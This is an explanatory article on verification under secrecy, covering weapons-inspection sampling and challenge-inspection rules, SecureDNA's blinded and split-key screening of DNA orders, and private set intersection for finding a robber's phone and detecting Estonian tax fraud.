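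A host that has committed to twelve missiles at a site can't change the entry to nine when it hears that inspectors are coming, but it can still move three missiles in from somewhere else. The proposal therefore begins with North Korea agreeing to a freeze on moving weapons between sites. Satellites would monitor for movement, and inspectors would tag the items they counted so the host couldn't present the same missile twice.

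The order of inspections also matters. The United States would gain more confidence from inspecting sites picked at random, but the authors accept that North Korea may prefer to choose, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A state that chooses the order can leave its most important sites until last and break off the talks before inspectors reach them, leaving the inspectors with accurate entries only for the least important sites.

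The seal depends on the hash function. If the host could find two inventories with the same fingerprint, it could later reveal whichever one suited it. With a 256-bit fingerprint, finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make, but researchers have found shortcuts for older functions such as SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and that the parties combine the two, so that the seal holds if either function is secure. The parties could also reseal the inventory with newer functions if doubts arose.

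More recently, researchers have looked for ways to check facts about the inventory without opening any entries. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describe a "Warhead Passport" that combines commitments with short zero-knowledge proofs to track each warhead. A host could use such proofs to show that its sealed records list no more deployed warheads than a treaty allows. Perry and Zhukov present the passport as a way to avoid intrusive physical inspection, but someone still has to check that the records describe real warheads. Both the escrow and the passport are designs on paper, and no state is known to have used either.

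### How many items to inspect

Inspectors usually can't check everything on a long list, so they draw a sample. Suppose a host declares 5,000 items, but 50 of them don't match their entries. A container might hold a mock-up, for example. The inspectors draw 300 items at random and test each one.

The chance that the first item is genuine is 4,950 in 5,000, or 99%. If it stayed at 99% for every draw, the chance of drawing 300 genuine items in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Each genuine item drawn slightly lowers the chance that the next one is genuine, so the exact figure is 4.5%. Inspectors who test 300 items, or 6% of the stock, therefore find at least one false item about 95% of the time.

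A sample's chance of exposing fraud depends mainly on the share of items that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the list. If 1% of 500,000 items were false, a sample of 300 would still expose the fraud about 95% of the time. The method becomes much weaker when the host falsifies only a tiny share of the items.

| False items among 5,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
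|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 290 |
| 20 | 71% | 690 |
| 5 | 27% | 2,250 |
| 1 | 6% | 4,750 |

Whether this is good enough depends on the weapon. Five missing rifles would not trouble a treaty partner, but five missing nuclear warheads would, because they could destroy five cities. When the weapons are few and very destructive, inspectors may have to test almost all of them.

These figures also assume a perfect test. If the test missed one false item in five, the chance of catching at least one of 50 false items with 300 draws would fall from 95% to about 91%. A warhead test that wrongly failed 5% of genuine items, the rate used in the Princeton simulations, would produce about 15 false alarms in a sample of 300, and inspectors would have to repeat those measurements before accusing anyone.

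The host must not be able to predict or influence the draw. To ensure this, each side commits to a random number by sealing it, then both sides open their numbers, and the sum determines which items to inspect. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The host must also seal the inventory before the draw, or it could correct the chosen entries and leave the rest false.

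### Sites that are not on the list

None of this reveals an item the host never listed. A state could declare 5,000 genuine warheads, pass every test and hide another 50 in a tunnel.

The map in the escrow offers some help, because a host that hides a site has to commit to a false entry for a particular square. If the United States suspected activity at some location, it could send North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea would have to prove whether its inventory listed a site there. If the site was listed, the two sides would wait for the scheduled inspection. If not, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the host a reason to declare everything from the start.

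The number of questions would need a limit, since an inspector who could ask about every square would soon have the target list that the escrow was meant to protect. Each question also gives the host a hint about what the other side's intelligence services have seen. And the inspector needs some reason to suspect a particular place. If a single hidden site occupied one square, 300 squares picked at random would include it 0.2% of the time. (The grid takes in some sea and parts of neighbouring countries, but even without those the chance would be under 1%.)

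The escrow also assumes that a special inspection is available. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already gives every member the legal right to request one, called a challenge inspection, at any place in another member state, declared or not. The host can't veto it. The Executive Council, the governing body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

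The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the detailed rules. The requesting state names the site, draws a perimeter around it and explains its concern. The OPCW chooses the inspectors, none of whom may come from the requesting or the inspected state, though the requesting state may send an observer. For an undeclared site, the latest permitted times are as follows.

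| Time from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | Nothing yet, but it learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after | Started recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 hours after | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after | Let them inside |

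A host that uses all the time available therefore has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. For the first 24 hours, it need not record what leaves. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can photograph the traffic, search departing vehicles within agreed limits, and sample air, soil and waste water in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But they have no right to search people or private cars leaving the site. Five days may be enough to empty a small laboratory, but it is not enough to dismantle a large chemical plant and remove every trace of what it made.

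The inspectors have up to 84 hours inside the site, unless the host agrees to more. The host must give as much access as it can but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement the treaty calls managed access. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays with shrouds, and log off its computers. It may also restrict sample analysis to the presence or absence of the chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. This restriction acts as an information barrier, since a full analysis could reveal a company's manufacturing process.

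Another option is random selective access, in which the host limits the number or percentage of buildings the inspectors may enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. The same rule can apply to rooms within a building. If the inspectors may enter five of a site's 20 buildings and one building holds illegal weapons, they have only a one-in-four chance of entering it, but a cheating host can't know in advance which buildings they will choose.

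A host that shrouds an item must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is not violating the treaty. It might lift part of the shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it does too little, the inspectors can't force their way in, but their report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. The report will therefore record a refusal, but this doesn't prove a violation, because an innocent host might also refuse if the shroud covers something valuable.

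No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's 29 years. There have been practice runs, and Spain reported on one to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1992, before negotiators had finished the treaty. Governments have accused one another of violations without using the procedure. Even when chemical attacks continued in Syria after it joined the treaty in 2013, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead.

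The rules may explain some of this restraint. A state that demands an inspection has to reveal where it suspects a violation, and the host then has days to remove the evidence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and a guilty host has an official report in its favour. The right to inspect may still deter some violations, but with no case on record it is hard to tell how well it would work against a determined host.

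### The dispute over biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, provides for no routine or challenge inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme for years. In the 1990s, members began to negotiate a binding protocol to add verification. The draft under negotiation in 2001 called for declarations of relevant facilities, visits to a random selection of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

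In July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the protocol. He argued that it would not make compliance easier to verify, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security information and American companies' commercial secrets at risk. The negotiations needed consensus, so they stopped.

Managed access and similar methods can reduce the risk to secrets, although this is harder in biology than in chemistry. A company's most valuable secret may be a living organism, and anyone who leaves with a few cells of it on a swab can grow more. Testing samples on site for a short list of agents and then destroying the samples would help.

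The complaint that inspections would find too little is harder to answer. The convention bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation depends largely on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, and the tanks that grow bacteria for medicine can grow them for weapons. Even a reliable test for anthrax would not show whether the laboratory was breaking the law. Thousands of institutions do such work legitimately, and any of them could conceal a weapons programme. Inspectors can still compare a site with its declared purpose, for instance by asking why a vaccine laboratory needs so much production capacity or equipment for making fine powders, but the answers call for judgement and rarely establish whether the site is violating the convention.

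*Erklärung Chinas und der Russischen Föderation zur Stärkung des Übereinkommens* (2021), a German version of a joint statement, calls for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. The two governments blame the United States for walking out when consensus was close, and say that advances in science have since made biological weapons more likely. They also complain that the United States runs more than 200 biological laboratories abroad without adequate openness. Russia later accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukraine, but has never proved it. The accusations are poor evidence of a violation, but they illustrate an argument for inspections. At present, an accused state has no agreed way to clear itself, and its accuser never has to let the claim be tested.

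Members returned to the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group whose seven topics include compliance and verification. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, most delegations broadly support the direction of the group's draft report, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Russia's objections seem inconsistent with its call for a stronger convention. The American position is also unclear. President Trump promised in September 2025 to lead efforts to enforce the convention and proposed an AI system to verify it, but in August 2026 the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

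Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, by the end of that session. They had settled almost all of the paragraphs on compliance and verification that were still open, but those paragraphs list what future discussions of verification might cover and do not create an inspection system. The agreement is provisional, and no state is committed to any part of it unless all of them accept the whole. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as one of the issues still deeply in dispute.

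The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Investigators under the protocol could look into an alleged attack, but too late to stop a secret programme from producing the weapon.

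### Nuclear inspection after New START

The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia the right to 18 short-notice inspections a year at each other's bases. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which the host kept under covers that hid their design. The two countries also exchanged data on their forces and gave each missile a unique identifier. They stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The legal right to inspect ended when New START expired in February 2026. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a report from a disarmament research centre in Vienna, calls the challenges now facing arms control unprecedented.

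Most of the inspections that continue are in states without nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries that have renounced these weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian use. Many of these countries have also accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice. In the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the agency inspects only civilian facilities that the government has offered for inspection, and has no right to count warheads. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests, but the treaty that would allow inspectors to visit a suspected test site has never entered into force.

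The United States and Russia can still watch each other with satellites, which show silos, bases and construction work but not how many warheads a missile carries. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its forces from them, but the treaty has lapsed.

*Demonstrative Verification* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, proposes a way for a state to show restraint on its own, without negotiating with a rival or admitting foreign inspectors. A state that had promised to limit its land-based missiles would publish a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos. It would then show that silos chosen using publicly available random numbers were empty, and anyone with access to commercial satellite images could check. The proposal doesn't cover missiles on submarines or trucks, which a state could build up while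 it displayed its empty silos.

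## Screening DNA orders against a secret list of hazards

Companies that make DNA to order face a verification problem in which both they and their customers have secrets. A customer sends a DNA sequence as a text file, written in the four letters of the genetic code (A, C, G and T), and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Almost all customers want DNA for ordinary research or medicine, but someone could order parts of a virus that might start a pandemic. As ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains, a company that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fulfils, delays or rejects the order.

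Customers want to keep their sequences secret, and screeners need to protect their list of hazards. An unpublished enzyme or vaccine may be a small firm's most valuable asset, and the firm will not want to show it to an outside screening service. Office printers can recognise banknotes from a fixed set of patterns that are of little use to anyone who extracts them, but a list of biological hazards needs frequent updates because biologists regularly discover new threats. Publishing an entry for a little-known virus would alert attackers to it. If the list were detailed enough to catch altered versions of a virus, attackers could also use it to find the alterations it missed.

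SecureDNA, a free system designed by an international group of biologists and cryptographers, tries to protect both secrets. The SecureDNA Foundation launched it in late 2022, and unlike the warhead protocols, it is already available for companies to use. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) describes it as the first fully privacy-preserving and cryptographically verifiable screening system. Its design is easiest to understand by first looking at simpler versions that would fail.

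### From a plain fingerprint to a split key

SecureDNA screens orders as short as 30 letters. Suppose a company cuts each order into overlapping windows of that length, so a 1,500-letter order yields 1,471 windows. The company then needs to find out whether any of them is on the list.

The simplest design uses a plain hash. The list's maintainers hash every hazardous window and publish only the hashes. Companies hash the windows in their orders and look for matches, so they don't have to share any order outside the company.

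This fails because there are too few possible windows. Each of the 30 letters has four options, so there are 4³⁰ possible windows, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A graphics card that computes ten billion fingerprints a second could try them all in under four years, and a thousand such cards could do it in 32 hours. An attacker checking for a particular virus would need far fewer guesses, because a genome of 30,000 letters has only 29,971 windows. An ordinary laptop could test them all almost at once.

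Longer windows would make guessing impractical, but an attacker could then order a hazard in pieces too short to fill a window. The long random number that protects a commitment doesn't help either, because every company must get the same fingerprint from the same sequence.

A keyed hash fixes part of the problem. The calculation also uses a secret number, the key *k*, and nobody can compute the fingerprint of a guess without it, so a thief who steals only the list can't test guesses against it. But the companies need the key to look up their own orders, and if hundreds of them have it, a thief could steal it from any one of them. If the maintainers keep the key to themselves, the companies have to send them the sequences.

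The third design puts the key on a separate machine, a keyserver, and hides the sequences from it by a method called blinding. A function H turns each window *x* into an element of a mathematical group. Raising an element of this group to a power is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponent from the result.

1. The company picks a random number *b* and sends the keyserver H(x)^b.
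2. The keyserver raises this to the power *k* and returns H(x)^(bk).
3. The company removes *b* by raising the answer to the power 1/*b*, which leaves H(x)^k.
4. The company sends H(x)^k to the database, where the maintainers have stored every hazardous window in the same form, and learns whether there is a match.

In an example with small numbers, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, H(x) is 2, *b* is 4 and *k* is 7. The company sends 2⁴, which is 16. The keyserver computes 16⁷, which leaves a remainder of 18, and returns it. In this group exponents repeat every 11 steps, so raising a number to the power 3 undoes the power 4 (because 3 × 4 = 12, one more than 11). The company computes 18³ and gets 13. This equals 2⁷, the keyed fingerprint of the window, and the company has obtained it without receiving the 7 or sending the keyserver the 2.

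The keyserver's operator can't work out the window from the number 16. A different window, with H(x) equal to 3, would also have produced 16 if the company had picked 6 as its random number. Every possible window is equally consistent with 16. Anyone could find *k* in this example by trying exponents, but the real system uses a group too large for that.

A thief who broke into a single keyserver would still get the whole key. SecureDNA therefore divides the key among several servers, using a method invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. In an example with five servers, any three can answer a query but two cannot. The key is the height of a parabola at zero, and each server holds the parabola's height at one other point. It takes three points to determine a parabola. If the key is 7, the parabola is 7 + *z* + *z*², and each height is replaced by its remainder after division by 11, the servers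 hold the following shares:

| Server | Share of the key | Reply when the company sends 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 |

Each server raises 16 to the power of its share of the key. If servers 1, 2 and 3 reply, the company cubes the first reply, divides by the cube of the second and multiplies by the third. The result is 18, the same answer a single server with the whole key would give. Other groups of three need different powers but produce the same number. No machine has to put the key together to answer a query, and screening continues if two servers break down.

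Two dishonest operators who pooled their shares would learn nothing about the key, because every possible value of *k* fits some parabola through their two points. Three could compute the key and, with a copy of the database, test guesses about what is on the list of hazards. With a record of the companies' lookups, they could test guesses about what customers had ordered. The protection therefore depends on the operators being independent enough that no three collude. A dishonest operator could also send back a wrong number to stop a hazard from being matched, and the protocol's designers added protection against this.

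### Altered sequences and repeated questions

Two windows have the same fingerprint only if they are identical, because changing one letter produces an unrelated fingerprint. Conventional screening software can measure how closely an order resembles a known hazard. SecureDNA cannot do this with fingerprints, so it has to predict altered versions of hazards and list them in advance.

The database can't list every variant of a hazard. A 30-letter window has 90 variants with one letter changed, 3,915 with two and 109,620 with three, so listing them all for a genome of 30,000 letters would take about 3.4 billion entries, most of them for sequences that no longer work. SecureDNA's curators select a sample of the mutants likely to remain functional and keep the selection secret, so someone who alters a virus can't tell which changes the database covers. According to the MIT Media Lab, the entries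 are spread across each hazard's whole genome, and the curators leave out any that match unrelated sequences in GenBank, a public library of genetic data. This should keep false alarms rare enough to automate the screening and reduce its cost.

SecureDNA's developers tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. (A base pair is one letter of the sequence and its partner on the opposite strand.) Because the orders were real, the test is a good way to measure speed and false alarms. But genuine customers hardly ever order hazardous sequences, so finding out how many the system misses requires deliberate attempts to get them past the screen.

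Cryptography can't make the list completely secret, because the system has to reveal whether a sequence matches it. Anyone with access can therefore test a guess by submitting it. SecureDNA limits the number of queries, which prevents anyone from copying the whole list but does much less to hide whether a particular virus is on it. If each user could test a million windows a day, trying every possible window would take about three billion years, but testing all the windows of one 30,000-letter genome would use only 3% of a day's allowance.

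The operators make copying even harder by periodically choosing new mutants and recomputing all the fingerprints. A new key also makes stolen shares of the old one useless for future queries. But Sherman and colleagues point out that the hazards' original sequences stay on the list, so these changes only slow down an attacker who is looking for those sequences.

When Sherman and colleagues raised this with the SecureDNA team, the team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards, and that secrecy matters mainly for the few newly discovered ones. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, but they observe that a much simpler design would be enough if the list were public, because each company could keep a copy and screen orders on its own computers. The keyservers are therefore worth their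 complexity only if the list contains hazards that attackers don't already know about, or if hiding the choice of mutants makes evasion much harder.

A list also can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. The software's developers released updates that caught most of the redesigned versions. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that American officials had planned to require companies, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Less than two weeks before that date, the government still had not published its promised guidance on how to do this.

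Software that predicts a sequence's function would raise the secrecy problem again. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* mentions a start-up, Radical Numerics, that claims its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A company could run such a model without showing its orders to anyone else, but an attacker who obtained a copy could test designs against it without rate limits or monitoring.

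### Certificates and exemptions

A regulator may want to know that a company screens its orders, but customers will not want the regulator to read the orders. SecureDNA can issue a signed certificate that screening took place. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the sequence, which is a form of output verification.

The certificate covers only the file the company submitted. A dishonest company could screen a harmless sequence, obtain the certificate and make something else, just as the owner of the chemical plant could move a sensor to another pipe. To catch this, an inspector would have to take vials at random, read the DNA in them and compare it with the screened files. This would reveal the sampled customers' sequences to the inspector, unless a machine made the comparison and reported only whether the DNA matched the files.

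Some customers have good reasons to order listed sequences, for example to develop a vaccine. SecureDNA lets them use exemption tokens. A biosafety officer, the person responsible for safe practice at a research institution, approves a customer for particular sequences and signs a token listing those sequences. When the customer submits the token with an order, the system checks the officer's signature, then the signature of whoever authorised the officer, and so on up to a root certificate that SecureDNA distributes with its software. A separate step checks that the person using the token is its rightful holder. If all the checks pass, the company may make the sequences listed in the token, but the token doesn't cover other hazards.

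Exemptions make part of the decision depend on a biosafety officer instead of cryptography. The officer has to judge whether the customer's purpose is legitimate, which comparing sequences cannot establish. A careless or corrupt officer can approve the wrong person, and the system will still accept the token as valid.

### An independent examination

Sherman and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, studied the system's source code, watched the traffic of a working copy and used software that searches a protocol for logical flaws. They had to reconstruct much of the design from the code because the written descriptions were incomplete. The documents also gave no precise statement of what the system should guarantee, so the researchers inferred four security goals:

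- Only the curator of the list may know the hazardous sequences in it.
- Only the customer and the company may know what the customer has ordered.
- The company must receive a correct answer about whether the order contains a listed hazard.
- The company must be able to tell whether a customer with an exemption token may receive the sequences ordered.

The first two goals concern privacy and the other two concern verification. The researchers had the impression that the SecureDNA team cared most about keeping orders secret, because companies won't adopt a system that exposes their customers. That goal is also the best protected. If the encryption between the machines failed, orders would stay secret, but the system would no longer achieve the other three goals.

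The researchers found a weakness in how the machines confirmed one another's identity, but they did not break the cryptography. An attacker could have used the weakness in some circumstances to get around the rate limits, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed it.

The researchers compare their work with a well-known case from 1995, when Gavin Lowe used an analysis tool to find a logical flaw in an authentication protocol published 17 years earlier. Cryptographers had already proved strong properties of SecureDNA's central calculation, but those proofs did not cover the certificates, the rate limits or how the parts fit together. A secure system also needs precise specifications, careful handling of keys and sound engineering.

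Control of the system is also less widely shared than the division of the key among several servers may suggest. The SecureDNA Foundation generates the key, creates the root certificates, approves the companies and biosafety officers that apply for certificates, and releases the software and its updates. Sherman and colleagues call it the singular root of trust. A dishonest administrator could keep a copy of the key or release an update that ignored a hazard. Users can inspect the published code, but they also need to know that the servers run it and that nobody has tampered with the secret list, so they have to trust whoever is allowed to change the list.

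SecureDNA's team told the researchers that it relies heavily on unpublished monitoring code to detect and stop unusual behaviour. The monitoring may work well, and attackers would benefit from knowing exactly what triggers an alert, but outsiders can't verify it and the analysis did not evaluate it. The analysis also did not examine whether SecureDNA's biologists had chosen the right sequences, which matters at least as much for catching an attacker.

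### Orders that escape the screen

Attackers may try to avoid detection by splitting an order among several companies and joining the pieces. Short windows make this harder because any piece that contains a listed window will set off an alarm. Attackers could still combine pieces that each look harmless, and no single company can see such a combination.

Detecting a hazard split across orders from different companies requires linking those orders, which blinding and separate records prevent. The companies could pool their orders, but this would create the central collection of trade secrets that SecureDNA was meant to avoid. Secure multiparty computation could in principle search the records without pooling them, but it would have to recognise pieces that fit together among a huge number of unrelated orders, perhaps placed months apart under different names. No one has yet put such a system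 into general use.

An attacker can also avoid screening by sending the order to a laboratory that doesn't screen, or by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000, as Sherman and colleagues note. SecureDNA can't screen an order that nobody submits, just as weapons inspectors can't check a site they don't know about.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. It wants more than 80% of the companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised a given hazard, only 72% of all companies would stop the order. An attacker who tried three companies at random would have a 63% chance of finding one that let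 it through, unless an earlier refusal led to an investigation, so reporting refused orders may matter as much as refusing them.

Joshua and colleagues also want policies to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. This is hard to combine with public certification, because honest customers need to know which suppliers have certificates, and attackers can use the same information to find the ones that don't.

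### The legal duty to screen

American policy began with voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how industry turned this guidance into its own standards, and how the government later made screening a condition of research funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness agency (ASPR), explains that recipients of federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, companies initially had to check each stretch of 200 letters. SecureDNA checks stretches less than a sixth as long. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

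The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must now buy only from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

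NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the screening software and the suppliers by trying to get hazards past them. This testing is a considerable improvement in verification, because companies have largely vouched for themselves until now. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

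The policy also covers privately owned machines. A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The machine becomes part of the root of trust because its owner physically controls it and may try to disable this lock. Machines already in private hands may not have one.

The main gap is that the duty applies only to recipients of federal money. A private laboratory that takes no federal money can buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little commercial reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding. NTI therefore wants Congress to extend the duty to the whole market by law.

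In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Commerce to issue binding regulations. The announcement from Cotton's office, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), presents the bill as a way to keep American innovations from bad actors without hampering the industry. PolicyRisk's summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. It also lists a duty to support privacy-preserving detection of split orders, a capability the industry does not yet have.

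Compulsory screening has wide support. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, which calls for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation, which would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026) objects that the Senate bill doesn't address sequences redesigned by AI. NTI wants the final law to require NIST to test screening software against such sequences, and hopes the next Congress will combine the Senate bill with a similar House bill early in 2027.

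The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. The act needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology broadly but does not explicitly require screening of DNA orders.

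China matters a great deal to screening because it has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's count. If the United States alone required screening, attackers could order from a country with looser rules. ChinaTalk argues that Washington and Beijing should discuss screening in their talks on AI, since it is a narrow measure that neither has a strong reason to oppose. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that screening could spread without a treaty. If foreign companies had to screen in order to sell to American customers, many might screen orders from every country. The requirement would have much less effect on suppliers willing to forgo American customers.

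## Searching private records and phones for one pattern

A plot can leave traces with several companies, as when someone splits a dangerous DNA order among suppliers. Investigators usually collect everybody's records and search them in one place. Private set intersection, a form of secure multiparty computation, finds the entries that several lists share without collecting the lists, and keeps all other entries hidden.

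### One phone near three banks

Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, describes a gang that robbed banks in three cities in Arizona and Colorado in 2010. Because a witness had seen gang members talking on a mobile phone, the FBI obtained records of the phones near each bank during the robberies, about 150,000 in total, and found one that appeared in all three sets. Agents arrested its owner and proved he was one of the robbers, but they had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders.

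Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to find the one phone without exposing the rest. They published a faster version two years later. It needs several agencies that each hold a key. Yale Alumni Magazine gives the examples of the police, the judge who authorises the search and a legislative oversight body. The search then works like this:

1. A repository stores every phone number encrypted with the public keys of all the agencies. This encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so the same number looks different in every record and nobody can match the records as they stand.
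2. The agencies agree on which sets to compare, and each creates a temporary secret key.
3. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of the original encryption and adds a layer made with its temporary key. The new kind of encryption has no randomness, so identical numbers come out identical. The other agencies' layers keep the numbers unreadable throughout.
4. The agencies look for scrambled numbers that occur in every set.
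5. If there are only a few, the agencies remove the temporary layers from those entries alone. If there are far more than expected, any agency can delete its key, and nobody can read any of them.

The arithmetic from the DNA example, which takes remainders after division by 23, also works here. Suppose the agencies' temporary keys are 3, 5 and 7, and each agency raises every number to the power of its key.

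| Bank | Phones nearby | The same phones after all three agencies have applied their keys |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 8 | 18, 12, 13 |
| B | 6, 9, 16 | 12, 3, 4 |
| C | 2, 6, 9 | 18, 12, 3 |

Only 12 appears in every row. The agencies undo their three steps on that entry and get 6, the phone that was near all three banks. They can also see that another phone was near both A and C, but not which one. Plain hashes would fail here as they did with DNA, since the graphics card in that example could try all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in a second.

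*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) reports that the original program took 116 minutes to search 150,000 encrypted records. The improved version took 10.5 minutes, mainly because it processed many records at once on better machines. Both are fast enough for an investigation that takes days. These were laboratory experiments, and no police force seems to have adopted the method.

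The system requires trusting the agencies, because if all of them pooled their keys, they could read the whole repository, which would hold the encrypted movements of everyone with a phone. Segal and colleagues therefore combine the cryptography with a legal rule that any search that uses the private data of people who are not suspects must follow a public procedure. Investigators may still keep the details of a case secret. There was no such procedure in the robbery case, so outsiders can't tell whether the FBI kept the bystanders' numbers or passed them on.

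The same researchers also designed an encrypted search for a suspect's contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three calls out from one suspect covers about 27,000 people. One call to a popular pizza restaurant can add everyone else who phoned it. Their program produced an encrypted list of about 27,000 people in under two minutes. Investigators would then compare it with other lists, such as phones that were near a crime, and decrypt only the numbers that appeared in all of them.

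### Estonia's tax records

Value-added tax gives companies a reason to hide sales or exaggerate purchases, and Estonia's tax board estimated that avoidance cost the country more than 220 million euros a year. In 2013, parliament passed a law to detect this by comparing sellers' records with buyers'. Companies would have to report their transactions with any partner if they did more than 1,000 euros of business together in a month. The president blocked the law, partly because it would create a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets.

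The software company Cybernetica then worked with the tax board on a prototype that would make the comparison without the database. *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, describes how each company would split its figures into random-looking shares and send them to three servers. The tax board, the traders' association and a state registry centre would each run one server. If company A reported selling 10,000 euros of goods to company B, but B reported buying 20,000 euros' worth from A, the servers would flag the discrepancy. The board would see only the risk scores and could then ask for the detailed records of the suspicious companies.

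Unlike the missile example, this arrangement has a form of input verification. If a company enters a false figure, that figure will conflict with its trading partner's unless the partner enters a matching false one, which two companies with the same owner could easily arrange.

Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that the prototype would need ten days to process a month of Estonian business transactions (50 million, by 80,000 companies) on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The tax board already processed its returns in three days. *Sharemind*, Siim's presentation of Cybernetica's system, reports a later test on rented cloud computers with 100 million transactions by the same number of companies. The test took 2 hours and 48 minutes and cost $126 with all the servers in one region, and took just over five hours and cost $223 with servers in two European regions.

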